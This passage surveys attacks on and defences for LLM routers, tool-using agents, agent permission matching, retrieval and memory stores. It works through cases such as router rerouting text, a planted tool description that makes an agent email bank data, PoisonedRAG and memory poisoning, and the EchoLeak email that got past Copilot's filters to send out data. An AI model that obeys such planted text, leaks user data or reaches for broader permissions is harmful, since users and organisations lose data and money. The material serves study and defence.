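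*Rerouting LLM Routers* (2025) showed that an attacker can find one piece of text that shifts the router's estimate for almost any request. When the attacker had full access to the router, adding that text to every request moved at least 88% of those bound for the weak model to the strong one.

*RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared attacks on four routers, each set to send half of the requests to GPT-4o and half to Mixtral, a weaker model. The table shows how many of the requests bound for one model went to the other when the attacker could see the router's scores.

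| Router | Maths problems moved to the strong model | Maths problems moved to the weak model | Harmful requests moved to the weak model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to past requests | 89.6% | 71.4% | 44.8% |
| Matrix factorization | 99.2% | 94.8% | 92.4% |
| BERT classifier | 98.6% | 74.2% | 23.4% |
| Fine-tuned language model | 85.8% | 10.4% | 8.7% |

Moving requests to the strong model wastes money, and moving maths problems to the weak one lowers the quality of the answers. For either attack, someone has to intercept other people's requests and add text to them, and an attacker who can do that could probably do worse things. An ordinary user can carry out the attack with harmful requests. Mixtral complied with 76% of the harmful prompts and GPT-4o with 10.4%, so routing strongly affects whether a harmful prompt succeeds. With the matrix factorization router, the attack raised the share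 that succeeded from 42.8% to 73.4%. The researchers also cite a reported case in which a user put "Respond quickly" before a harmful request, and GPT-5's router passed it to a less secure model.

Their defence, RerouteGuard, is a filter in front of the router. It pairs each new request with four known normal ones, and a trained network uses their embeddings to classify each pair as the same kind or different kinds. If more than half of the pairs are classified as different, the filter blocks the request. It detected nearly all the attacks in the tests and took 0.009 seconds per request, less than any of the routers.

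The filter raises few false alarms for normal users, but the exact rate is unclear. The paper puts the average below 2.5% in its introduction and below 4% in its conclusion. On 11,421 difficult but honest questions, the kind that most need the strong model, the filter was right 96% of the time, so it would have blocked about one in 25.

RerouteGuard is itself an embedding match with the authority to refuse a request, and attackers can target it too. When they could use the filter's internal workings to adjust their text, 26% to 32% of attacks succeeded. The blocking tests used text that pushes simple questions to the strong model, so they don't measure how well the filter stops harmful requests from reaching the weak one.

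A router can make that mistake without an attacker. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Quality in Large Language Model Routing*, ranked 12 models by usefulness and by security, which here means refusing harmful requests and resisting planted instructions. Qwen3.5-27B came fourth for usefulness and ninth for security, while Foundation-Sec-8B came ninth and first. A router that uses a single quality score can therefore send a sensitive request to a poorly protected model. Their alternative predicts the two qualities separately and combines them:

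score = (1 − w) × usefulness + w × security

The weight w is the estimated probability that the request is security-sensitive. On security requests, this router closed 72.0% of the gap between random choice and the best possible choice, compared with 39.1% for R2-Router, the strongest earlier router overall. But w also comes from an embedding of the request, so the request's wording can influence it. Operators could make safety depend less on the routing by applying the same safety filter to every model's replies.

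### Checking a call without reading the descriptions

A planted tool description can do harm even if the agent never uses that tool. The model receives all the descriptions together, so text attached to one tool can change how the model uses another. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Twice Before You Act*, give the example of a user who asks for a bank transfer. The description of an unrelated backup tool contains an instruction to email the account information to a given address for verification before any transfer. The agent uses its legitimate email tool to send the data to the attacker, then makes the transfer.

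Their defence, Tool-Guard, examines each proposed call before it runs. It checks whether the call fits the user's request and the steps taken so far. It also checks whether the call's arguments, such as the recipient of a payment, come from the request or from the output of an earlier tool. A language model makes both judgements, but it isn't given the tool descriptions, so text planted in them can't lead it to approve the call.

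If a call fails, Tool-Guard moves the call's intended tool to a separate list. The agent then plans the step twice, once with each list's descriptions, and Tool-Guard checks the resulting call. In the example, the email tool would move to the separate list, away from the backup tool's description, but the agent could still use it if the task required an email.

A test of Tool-Guard used 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a security benchmark for agents, with instructions planted in about 40% of the tools. With GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded in 10.3% of tasks without the defence and in none with it. Attackers who knew the design and optimised their text against it succeeded in 15.5% of tasks without the defence and in two of the 97 tasks (2.1%) with it.

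In a test with GPT-4o, the checks alone stopped as many attacks as the full system, but the agent completed only 55.7% of ordinary tasks, compared with 72.2% when it could also replan from separate lists. Tool-Guard used about 1.45 times as many tokens as an undefended agent and took about 3.7 times as long. The average banking task took 15 seconds instead of 4.

Tool-Guard's check on arguments accepts values from earlier tool output, so an account number that an attacker put in an invoice might pass as legitimate once the agent has read the invoice. Tool-Guard also checks only whether a call makes sense, not whether the user has the right to make it.

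### Selection and permission

How much harm a wrong choice does depends largely on whose permissions the tool runs with. Suppose a wholesaler's assistant has one tool that shows a refund's status and another that pays a refund. A sales clerk types "sort out the £900 refund on order 4417", wanting to know why the customer hasn't received it. The payment tool's description scores slightly higher, so the model calls it with the order number and the amount.

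In one version of the system, the assistant logs in to the payment system with a service account that can refund any order. The payment system checks only that account and pays £900, so the assistant has become a confused deputy. If planted text had also changed the destination, the money would have gone to the attacker.

In the other version, the call runs with the clerk's own session. The clerk may view any order but can refund only up to £50, so the payment system rejects the call. The clerk sees an error and rephrases the question. The embedding match is as wrong as before, but it delays the clerk by a few seconds instead of costing £900.

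The clerk's manager, who can refund up to £1,000, might type the same sentence. The permission check would pass, as it did for the cached order to sell shares, so the system also needs to check the call's arguments. A fixed rule could compare them with the order's record, refuse a refund that has already been paid and allow payment only to the card that the customer used. The manager could still trigger an outstanding refund by accident, but the right customer would receive the right amount.

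These checks work because the wholesaler controls the payment system. An attacker's tool runs on the attacker's server, and Dai and colleagues point out that the agent sees only the message that comes back. A fake status tool could return a plausible answer and keep the order details. Running the assistant with the clerk's rights limits the loss to data the clerk could see. To prevent the loss, the wholesaler has to decide in advance which publishers' tools the assistant may call and what data it may send them.

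## Where a match does grant access: face recognition and agent permissions

A phone that unlocks for its owner's face relies on a similarity score, unlike the wholesaler's payment system, which ignores such scores when it decides who may pay a refund. *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, a report from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), cites an estimate that 131 million Americans use face recognition every day, for example to open a phone or a banking app. Each time, software compares two embeddings and lets the person in if the embeddings are close enough. Face recognition is therefore an apparent counterexample to the view that a similarity score can never carry authority.

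When the owner enrols, a model computes an embedding of their face, and the phone stores it as a template. (Some biometric systems apply a secret transformation to templates before storing them, and similar schemes were later developed for text.) Each time someone tries to unlock the phone, the model computes a new embedding from the camera image, and the software compares it with the template. Voice verification does the same with recordings of speech. Developers train a face model on pairs of photos, raising the similarity score when both show the same person and lowering it when they show different people. As FAS notes, whether two photos show the same person has an objectively correct answer, so testers can count the mistakes.

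They count two kinds. If τ is the threshold:

false match rate (FMR) = P(score ≥ τ | different people)

false non-match rate (FNMR) = P(score < τ | same person)

Raising the threshold reduces false matches but makes the system miss more true ones. The American Civil Liberties Union ran photos of members of Congress through Amazon's face recognition service, which matched 28 of them to mugshots of other people. Amazon replied that the testers had used the default threshold of 80%, while its documentation recommended 99% for police work.

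### One comparison or a million

In one-to-one verification, a person first states who they are, perhaps by tapping a card, and the software compares their face with one template. In one-to-many identification, the software searches a whole collection of templates. If a search amounts to N separate comparisons, a stranger can expect N × FMR false matches, and:

P(at least one false match) = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

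Suppose an office with 2,000 employees sets its threshold so that the false match rate (FMR) is 1 in 10,000. A stranger who finds a lost card and tries the door has a 0.01% chance of getting in. If the office then abolishes the cards and the door opens for any of the 2,000 enrolled faces, the same stranger has a chance of about 18%, although the model and the threshold are unchanged.

| Templates searched | Expected false matches, FMR 1 in 10,000 | Expected false matches, FMR 1 in 1,000,000 |
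|---|---|---|
| 1 (card first) | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| 2,000 (office door) | 0.2 | 0.002 |
| 1,600,000 (mugshot collection) | 160 | 1.6 |

Large searches therefore need an extremely low FMR. FAS reports that the best system in one official test, searching 1.6 million mugshots, made a false identification in about 1 in 300 searches and missed a correct match in about 1 in 2,000. By the formula, that false identification rate requires an FMR of about 1 in 530 million. The formula is only approximate because some systems don't search by making N separate comparisons, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) notes on its page *FRTE Demographics*.

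Those searches compared one mugshot with others, but police often start from much worse images. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after a search matched him to a grainy photo of a hooded, partly hidden face and police arrested him without corroborating evidence. FAS counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States as of March 2026. The software had proposed a possible suspect, and the police treated that advice as a decision.

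### How accurate face matching is now

NIST tests face recognition algorithms continuously. *FRTE 1:1 Verification*, a summary by Neurotechnology, one of the competing vendors, gives the results as of October 19, 2026, for one algorithm from each of 451 developers.

| Photos compared | FMR | Best FNMR | Median FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa photo and border photo | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.78% |
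| Two border photos | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.28% | 4.70% |
| Border photo and kiosk photo | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

An unattended machine takes the kiosk photos, often at a bad angle or with part of the face cut off. On these photos, the median algorithm rejects more than one in eight genuine travellers, even with a looser limit on false matches. The table also leaves out a common commercial use, comparing a selfie with an identity card. ROC (2024), another vendor, said in a talk that nobody knows who is most accurate at this.

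False match rates differ widely between demographic groups. FAS reports that the top algorithm of March 2025 had a rate of about 1 in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, and about 1 in 50 for West African women over 65. NIST measured these rates between people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, at a threshold that gave 1 in 33,000 overall. The most extreme ratios are uncertain, because small groups give noisy estimates and a mislabelled photo can count as a false match. One company's chief scientist told FAS that the difference between racial groups is about 1.5-fold in practice. Still, a thief who is similar to the phone's owner in age, sex and origin probably has a better chance of unlocking it than the headline figure suggests.

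### What NIST requires around the match

NIST (2025) sets conditions for biometrics in SP 800-63B-4, the authentication volume of its *Digital Identity Guidelines*, which other organisations may adopt voluntarily. The false match rate (FMR) must be 1 in 10,000 or better for every demographic group at the same fixed threshold. The previous limit was 1 in 1,000, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance*. The false non-match rate (FNMR) should be below 5%.

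An FMR of 1 in 10,000 equals the chance of guessing a random four-digit PIN on the first try, so the number of tries matters. NIST allows five failures in a row, or ten if the system can detect fakes such as a printed photo or a mask. After that, the system must impose a delay of at least 30 seconds before each new attempt, and it must switch biometrics off after 50 failures in total (100 with fake detection). A stranger would have about a 1% chance of being accepted within 100 independent tries. Tries with the same face aren't independent, so the real figure could be higher or lower.

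The 1 in 10,000 rate also applies only to impostors who make no effort. NIST says systems should accept fewer than 7% of attempts that use a fake, a threshold 700 times as high. It requires face systems to include fake detection and bars voice comparison.

Face recognition that might accept one good mask in fifteen would be poor protection on its own, and NIST allows biometrics only together with a physical authenticator, something the person has. A system must also always offer an alternative without biometrics. NIST prefers the comparison to happen on the person's own device, because a central server is a target for larger attacks. In a typical phone, a successful match unlocks a cryptographic key that never leaves the hardware, so an attacker with a perfect mask would still need the phone.

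Even then, the match establishes only who is there. The bank's records, not a similarity score, determine which accounts that person may use. Face recognition thus shows that a match can help with authentication under strict conditions, but not that it can handle authorization.

### Matching an agent's permissions to its task

Some researchers want similarity to help with authorization as well, because AI agents usually hold far more permissions than they need. An agent typically carries an access token that lists scopes, which are named permissions such as "files.read". *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a scope doesn't specify the purpose of the task, the relevant documents or the permitted recipients. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) found that mainstream agents also use their excess permissions, commonly choosing a more powerful tool when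 a less powerful one would do.

El Helou, Troiani and colleagues (2025), a team at Cisco, propose a remedy in *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching*. A trusted proxy records the user's request before the agent sees it. This step is essential because an agent that could restate its own task could justify almost any permission. When the agent asks for permission to use a tool, the authorization server compares the recorded request with the tool's name and description. It issues a token only for tools that fit the request, and the permission ends with the task.

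The team built two versions of the comparison. In the embedding version, a language model writes a description of the ideal tool for the task. The server embeds this description and finds the closest match among all available tools. It approves the agent's request if the closest match is the tool the agent requested and the score passes a threshold. The other version asks a language model whether the requested tool suits the task.

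To test them, the researchers built a dataset called ASTRA from 12 public MCP servers with 352 tools. They drew sets of one, two or three tools from the same server and had GPT-4o write three tasks for each set, which gave 1,056 tasks of each size. They then simulated agents that asked for the right tools and agents that asked for wrong ones. Of the wrong tools, 80% came from the same server as the right one and 20% from a different server. These are the results on the part of ASTRA reserved for testing:

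| Version | Tools the task needs | Accuracy | Needed tools approved | Approvals that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 1 | 77% | 55% | 99% |
| Language model | 1 | 96% | 99% | 93% |
| Language model | 2 | 86% | 82% | 89% |
| Language model | 3 | 72% | 57% | 81% |

The embedding version refused 45% of legitimate requests but approved very few wrong ones. If half the test requests were legitimate, as the accuracy figures imply, it approved about 0.6% of the wrong ones. The language model approved about 7% with one tool and 13% with three. The researchers tested the embedding version only on single-tool tasks, because it accepts only the closest tool and can't handle tasks that need several.

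The 0.6% error rate on ASTRA is about 60 times NIST's limit for faces. On Toucan, a public dataset whose tasks name the tools they need more explicitly, the embedding version approved 78% of the needed tools, but only 92% of its approvals were correct. This implies that it approved 6% to 7% of wrong requests, roughly ten times the rate on ASTRA.

Refusals add up when a task needs several tools. El Helou and colleagues report a false negative rate of 78% for three-tool tasks. That is close to the expected rate if the figure counts every task that loses at least one tool it needs, since 1 − 0.57³ is 81%. The results here also depend heavily on wording. On Toucan, the language model approved 86% of the needed tools in three-tool tasks.

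GPT-4o made the judgements in these tests, and current models are much stronger, so the language-model figures may be out of date. But on AuthBench, a benchmark described in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), frontier models still withheld access that tasks needed and granted access that they didn't need.

Later designs add other mechanisms to the match. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes CAPMAS, which also selects permissions by meaning but issues them in tokens that a holder can narrow but not broaden before passing them on. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) proposes treating a sufficiently concrete request as the authorization itself. For example, someone who asks an agent to transfer a quarter of their Citi balance to Chase authorizes that one transfer, and no permission remains afterwards.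 No fixed scope could express this, because the amount depends on the balance.

### Why the face match has the better claim

| | Face verification under NIST's rules | Matching permissions to a task |
|---|---|---|
| What the score measures | Whether two images show one person | Whether a tool suits a request |
| Who controls the input | A camera captures it, and an attacker has to fool the camera | Users, other agents and tool publishers write it |
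| Repeated attempts | At most 50 or 100 failures | Attackers can try out wording in private on a public model |
| What backs up the match | A physical device, usually with a cryptographic key | Whatever other policy the server applies |

The first row matters because an error rate means little without a right answer. NIST's testers know which photos show the same person, and they compute false match rates over more than a billion pairs. In ASTRA, the right tools are the ones GPT-4o wrote the task for, though another set might have worked as well. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) looked for the smallest set of permissions for tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's cloud services, and found more than one such set for 29.8% to 33.3% of the tasks. These sets always allowed different operations. For Google's services the share was only 3.2%, so the problem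 depends heavily on how a provider divides up its permissions.

The bigger difference is how much control an attacker has over the input. Faces aren't secret, but making a convincing fake takes work, and the attacker has to present it to a sensor. Text filters built on embeddings can be misled by added wording, which takes almost no effort to write. El Helou and colleagues drew their wrong requests at random and left requests that mimic an attacker to future work. Their 0.6% rate therefore covers only impostors who make no effort, and they have no equivalent of NIST's separate test with fakes. In their design, the tool's publisher also writes one of the two texts that the server compares, and attacks that use planted tool descriptions exploit that control.

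A defender of semantic matching could argue that face recognition was once unreliable too, and that text matching needs the same adversarial testing, cap on attempts and second factor. The first two would transfer fairly easily. A second factor is harder to find, because a user can prove possession of a phone, but possessing an object doesn't prove that a task needs a tool. The nearest equivalent is a permission that the user already holds.

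### A match that can only narrow

This suggests a middle position, in which a match may remove rights for the duration of a task but never add any:

rights for this task = rights already held ∩ rights that match the task

The symbol ∩ means that a right has to be in both sets. If an attacker manipulates the wording until everything matches, the agent ends up with the rights already held, as if there were no matching step. An inflated score can therefore at most remove a protection that most systems don't have today.

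*Bounded Agents* (2026) works out the rule for agents that delegate to other agents. It describes a scope S by its permitted resources R, action types A and data classes D, together with a list X of forbidden combinations of actions. Combining two scopes gives:

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

When two scopes combine, the agent keeps only the permissions that both allow, but it is bound by the prohibitions of either. The prohibitions are easy to overlook. If one scope forbids an agent from sending email after reading payroll data, a match that lifted this ban would give the agent a new right, even though it granted no new tool.

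Zhou and Zhang make the same distinction with an assistant that may send a report to a partner firm's contact. A trusted directory identifies the contact as Alice, and a retrieved document includes a request to copy in Bob as well. Both texts are relevant to the task, so there is no reason to expect a similarity score to separate them. Using the directory to identify Alice stays within the existing permission, but copying in Bob would need a wider permission, which only someone entitled to widen it can grant.

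El Helou and colleagues leave open which side of this line their system falls on, because they say only that the server "may" consult existing policies when it matches a request. The match decides access unless the server must also find the permission in a fixed policy, in which case the match can only narrow access. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) tests a setup in which reviewers set a firm upper limit by listing the permitted actions and resources for each task. The model can't write or extend the list, and the service checks every call against it.

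The rule gives little protection if that upper limit is too broad. An administrator who trusts the match to trim permissions may stop trimming them by hand and give the agent access to everything. The match then determines in practice what the agent can do, even though formally it still only narrows permissions. The wholesaler's assistant would be in this position if "rights already held" meant its service account's rights, so they have to be the clerk's. Misses are also common enough to matter. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning* cites a classifier that Anthropic uses to approve agents' actions, which missed 17% of a set of 52 overeager ones. With the clerk's £50 limit in place, such a miss costs at most £50 per refund.

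Narrowing the agent's permissions also can't prevent a wrong action that the user is allowed to take and that fits the wording of the task, such as the manager's £900 refund.

### When a right is wrongly withheld

Refusing access often does harm, but the rule assumes that it doesn't. Suppose an agent has to move files to a new server, and the matcher approves the tool that deletes the originals but refuses the one that writes the copies. The agent already held both rights, so the rule is satisfied, yet a careless agent destroys the files. Or suppose the matcher withholds read access to a list of blocked accounts, and the agent pays a fraudster it would otherwise have recognised. Some rights are safe only together, and a matcher that judges each tool separately, as both of El Helou and colleagues' versions do, can't take this into account.

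A refusal can also lead an agent to use a more dangerous tool. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* found that temporary failures made agents more likely to turn to higher-privilege tools. An agent that is denied a narrow tool because of a bad match may likewise turn to a broader one, if the match has left one available.

A system that blocks most three-tool tasks also leaves work undone, so it won't stay in use for long. Its operators will probably loosen the threshold or switch the matching off. *SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents respect permissions, supports having software enforce the denials that a program can check. It also concludes that model training must reduce failures on requests that users are entitled to make.

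Narrowing permissions can do less harm than this. In a case study from *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), a main agent had to judge a reported boundary change and gave parts of the work to AI agents acting as image, survey and legal analysts. After training, the main agent gave each analyst much narrower permissions than before, and the task still succeeded. One case can't show how often this happens. *Permission Denied* (2026) offers a way to measure that for coding agents, by running an existing benchmark with and without restrictions and comparing success and cost.

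Face recognition handles wrongful refusals better than most agent systems do. When NIST requires a non-biometric alternative, a user who is wrongly rejected loses some time but not the account. *MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark for multi-agent systems, uses a checker that would make a similar fallback possible. The checker compares a proposed call with the authorized scope and returns "match", "uncertain" or "mismatch". A mismatch requires positive evidence that the call exceeds the scope, and if the checking model fails, the result counts as uncertain, not as permission. A system could then refuse mismatches and send uncertain calls to a fixed rule or to a person for approval.

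The match shouldn't be able to remove a right whose absence would be dangerous, such as access to the list of blocked accounts or the power to cancel a stolen key. An administrator can mark those rights in advance, and the software can leave them out of the comparison.

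## Planted documents and memories that change what an assistant does

If an agent checks a list of blocked accounts before paying someone, a fraudster who can add a false entry to the documents it searches may get a payment through. This can happen even when every permission check works, because those checks verify who is making the request, not who wrote the text that the model reads.

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system selects a few passages by similarity score, and the model then interprets them. Planting text in the collection to change the outcome is called poisoning. Like a planted tool description, the text has to score high enough to be selected and then influence the model's output as the attacker intended.

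### Getting found and being believed

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, which appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, set out the two steps as conditions. The attacker picks a question Q and a false answer R, then adds a text P to the collection. P has to meet both conditions:

- **Retrieval:** P is among the k passages that score highest against Q.
- **Generation:** a model that reads P when answering Q gives the answer R.

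The conditions can conflict, because a copy of the question gets a very high score but contains no answer. The researchers therefore built P from two parts, a copy of the question followed by a false passage of about 30 words. GPT-4 wrote the passages, usually in two or three attempts. For the question "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?", it wrote a short news item in which Tim Cook leaves Apple for the job. The attacker needs no access to the embedding model, the language model or the rest of the collection.

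The main test used 2,681,468 passages from Wikipedia and 100 questions, with five planted texts per question. The search returned five passages, and Google's PaLM 2 answered from them. It gave the false answer to 97% of the questions. Texts with only one of the two parts did worse:

| Planted text | Share of the top five results it filled | False answers |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 100% | 3% |
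| False passage alone | 48% | 69% |
| Question and false passage | 96% | 97% |

The middle row shows that a false passage about the right subject often gets retrieved on its own. In a second collection, built for the HotpotQA benchmark, the false passage alone filled 99% of the places and succeeded every time.

The size of the collection gives little protection, because a planted text competes only with the few passages closest to the question. But the 97% figure comes from a test in which almost all of the five passages PaLM 2 received were planted, so the model had hardly any other text to compare them with.

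### One planted text and newer models

In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) allowed the attacker only one text of at most 100 words, and used only questions that the system had answered correctly before the attack. The table shows how often the model's reply contained the false answer, as a range across three collections.

| Approach of the planted text | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
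| States the false answer (PoisonedRAG) | 25–44% | 40–66% | 30–46% |
| Tells the model what to answer | 36–59% | 91–99% | 53–57% |
| Presents the false answer as a recent update | 36–57% | 80–91% | 69–91% |
| Names the right answer and explains it away | 41–61% | 62–77% | 31–44% |

GPT-5.2 did worse than the older GPT-4o against all four approaches, so newer models aren't reliably safer. The most effective text against GPT-5.5 uses a method from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025). The text states that older sources gave the right answer but newer records have changed it. It is hard to train a model to resist this, because companies use retrieval so that the model will prefer current documents to what it learned in training.

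These questions were about public facts, some of which the models already knew. A model does not already know a wholesaler's refund policy, so a planted policy might mislead it more often than a planted fact about a television series.

However, the scoring may exaggerate how well the attacks work. As in most work in this field, an attack counts as a success whenever the false answer appears anywhere in the reply, even if the model mentions it only to reject it. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, measured the difference this makes on 100 HotpotQA questions with one planted text each, mainly using a small model, Llama-3-8B. By text matching, the attack succeeded 60 times both with and without a defence called TrustRAG, which made the defence seem useless. When a second language model judged whether each reply endorsed the false answer, the attack succeeded 35 times without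 TrustRAG and 11 times with it.

Other defences gave mixed results:

- **Asking the model to be cautious.** Adding an instruction about unreliable evidence raised the endorsed false answers in Dahal and Xiong's test from 35 to 61.
- **Looking for unusual similarity scores.** A detector caught 59 of 60 successful attacks with one planted text, but none with five, when planted passages dominated the results.
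- **Comparing passages with the model's own knowledge.** In tests by Zhurekbay and colleagues, this lowered the success rates on GPT-5.2 to between 4% and 12%. On GPT-5-mini they stayed between 31% and 77%.
- **Answering from separate groups of passages and taking a vote.** This left rates of 8% to 37% on GPT-5.2. A vote can't help if most of the passages are planted.

Zhurekbay and colleagues didn't test the defences on GPT-5.5. Comparing passages with the model's own knowledge doesn't protect facts that exist only in a company's files.

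Most of these methods look for one bad document. *InceptionRAG* (Zhang, 2026) splits a false claim across several documents, which the model combines to reach the false conclusion. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time, and models with stronger reasoning were more vulnerable. Zhang's proposed defence isolates the documents from one another, but that would presumably also make it harder to answer legitimate questions that depend on more than one document.

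### Memories that outlast the session

Many assistants also keep long-term memory, a store of facts and preferences from earlier sessions that they search in later ones, often by similarity. The attacker doesn't need access to this store, because the assistant writes to it. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely states that the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. Without memory, an assistant might leak one invoice. If it stores the instruction as a preference, it may forward every later invoice, long after the email is no longer in its input.

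Memory adds a third condition, since the assistant first has to store the text:

P(success) = P(stored) × P(retrieved | stored) × P(used | retrieved)

Published figures often cover only one of these factors. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) report that planted memories led to the attacker's intended action in 60% to 89% of evaluations, counting only memories that had already been stored and retrieved. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns against reading that rate as the chance that a whole attack succeeds.

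Of the attack's stages, storage varied most between models. When a separate program managed the memory, it stored planted instructions about an agent's actions in 5.5% of cases with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 82.5% with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Once stored, the instructions were retrieved for 94% to 98% of requests on a related subject. Across all stages, the attack succeeded for 3.0% to 66.0% of related requests, depending on the model, and for at most 5.0% of unrelated ones.

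The gap between related and unrelated requests shows how much the attack depends on the false memory matching the request. An attacker can exploit this by listing requests the user is likely to make and rewording the false memory to maximize its average similarity to them. The attacker doesn't need to know what else the store contains.

Yang and colleagues followed planted text through five memory systems, using GPT-5.6-Luna as the agent. They added the text to a single tool result and let the agent carry on with ordinary tasks. The text affected at least one later session in 14.5% to 45.7% of runs, depending on the memory system, and in 30.1% to 71.0% after they optimised its wording. Filling the memory with about 50 harmless conversations beforehand weakened the attack. It then had no effect in one system, Letta, but still had an effect in 45.2% of runs in another, Memora.

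The planted text also multiplied, because an agent that acts on a false memory may record what it did and so create a second record with the same content. With the optimised text and a memory system called A-MEM, 63% of the later retrievals of poisoned material included such copies. An operator who deletes the original record may therefore leave the attack in place.

Companies already try to plant memories in real assistants. Microsoft (2026) describes "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages that open the visitor's assistant with a hidden instruction, such as one to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, but this count doesn't show how many prompts changed an assistant's recommendations.

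### Extracting memories through a tool

Planted text can also extract memories from a store. Providers commonly keep a separate memory for each user, tied to that user's identifier, so a malicious customer can't retrieve other people's records by asking about them. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed in *Isolated but Exposed* that this separation doesn't protect a user from a malicious tool that the user's own agent calls. The agent may include retrieved memories in the data it sends to the tool, and the tool's replies can prompt the agent to retrieve and send more.

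In a laboratory agent running GPT-5-mini, with 200 medical records in its memory, the tool recovered 47.0% of the records after 20 requests that called it and 80.0% after 200. The researchers then tested their own agents, with their own test data, on Dify and Coze, two commercial platforms for building agents. There the tool recovered between 29.5% and 67.5% of the records, and three of the six results were above 50%.

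Every search returned only the right user's records, so the separation between users worked as designed. The leak happened afterwards, when the agent passed those records on. An instruction not to send private data lowered the laboratory figure from 80.0% to 32.5%, and a filter on the tool's replies lowered it to 54.0%. The researchers recommend limiting which memories each tool can receive, but they didn't test this.

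### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security's Aim Labs found that one email from outside an organisation could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send out internal data. Copilot is the assistant in Outlook, Word, Teams and other Microsoft workplace programs, and it draws on an employee's mail and files. According to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), Aim, which named the attack EchoLeak, reported the flaw to Microsoft at the time and gave details only after the fix. The flaw's official identifier is CVE-2025-32711, and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists its severity as 9.3 out of 10.

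The attack had four steps:

1. The attacker emails an employee. The instructions in the email read as if they were meant for the employee, which helps them past Microsoft's filter for prompt injection.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about work. The search returns part of the email as relevant and places it in the model's input beside internal documents.
3. The model follows the instructions. It picks out sensitive data from its input and writes it into the web address of an image.
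4. The employee's browser tries to load the image, and this request carries the data to the attacker.

The second step depends on the same retrieval condition as before. The attacker can't know what the employee will ask, but a long email that covers many workplace topics gives the search many pieces to match. For the third and fourth steps, the attack had to get around a safeguard that removed outside links and a browser rule that limited where images could come from. *EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, describes the attack as a chain of several bypasses. The discoverers called it a "zero-click" attack because the employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything.

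In the discoverers' account, *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Ravia (2025) calls the technique an "LLM Scope Violation" and warns that it may also work on other assistants that use retrieval. The developer Willison (2025) had already seen simpler versions in a dozen products. He argues that the danger arises whenever a system can access private data, is exposed to an attacker's text and can send data out.

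Aim Labs showed that the attack worked, but nobody has reported a customer losing data to it. The evidence that no customer was harmed comes mainly from Microsoft. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports the company's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild and that customers didn't need to do anything.

Researchers have since found a related flaw in Copilot, CVE-2026-42824. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* explains that the instructions in this case were in a link the victim had to click. Copilot then searched for data the victim was allowed to see and put it into outgoing requests. Microsoft has fixed this flaw too, and there are no reports of real attacks.

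In both cases Copilot used only data the employee was allowed to read. Running an assistant with its user's rights, the usual remedy for a confused deputy, limits how much an attacker can take. It doesn't stop the theft, because the employee's rights cover the documents the attacker wants.

### The attacker's text belongs to the tenant

A tenant boundary wouldn't have stopped EchoLeak either. Tenant identifiers record whose data an item is, and the email was in the employee's own mailbox, so it would carry the employer's identifier even though an outsider wrote it.

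Suppose the wholesaler's assistant searches company policies and support tickets. A customer opens a ticket with the text "Where do we send refunds over £500? Since March, to the bank account on the claim form." A manager then asks the assistant where to send a £900 refund.

| Record | Tenant | Written by | Readable by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund policy: pay the original card | Wholesaler | Finance team | All staff |
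| Planted ticket: pay the account on the form | Wholesaler | Customer | Sales staff |

Both records pass a tenant filter and a check on what the manager may read, and only the "Written by" column distinguishes them. The ticket repeats the question almost word for word and contains a claim that it is recent, so it may well rank first and lead the model to accept it. Uploaded documents, calendar invitations and web pages that the company indexes can bring in outside text in the same way.

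### Recording where text came from

The system can fill in that column when it stores a record, using the login or the mail server rather than the text. A search for refund policies can then cover only records the finance team wrote, which excludes the ticket whatever its wording. This filter would also have excluded the unapproved policy in Eric's test if the column had recorded approval as well as authorship.

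But someone has to decide which sources count for which questions. If the system decides by similarity score, the wording of the question can again change which records the search admits. The label also won't help if someone in finance pastes the customer's text into the policy.

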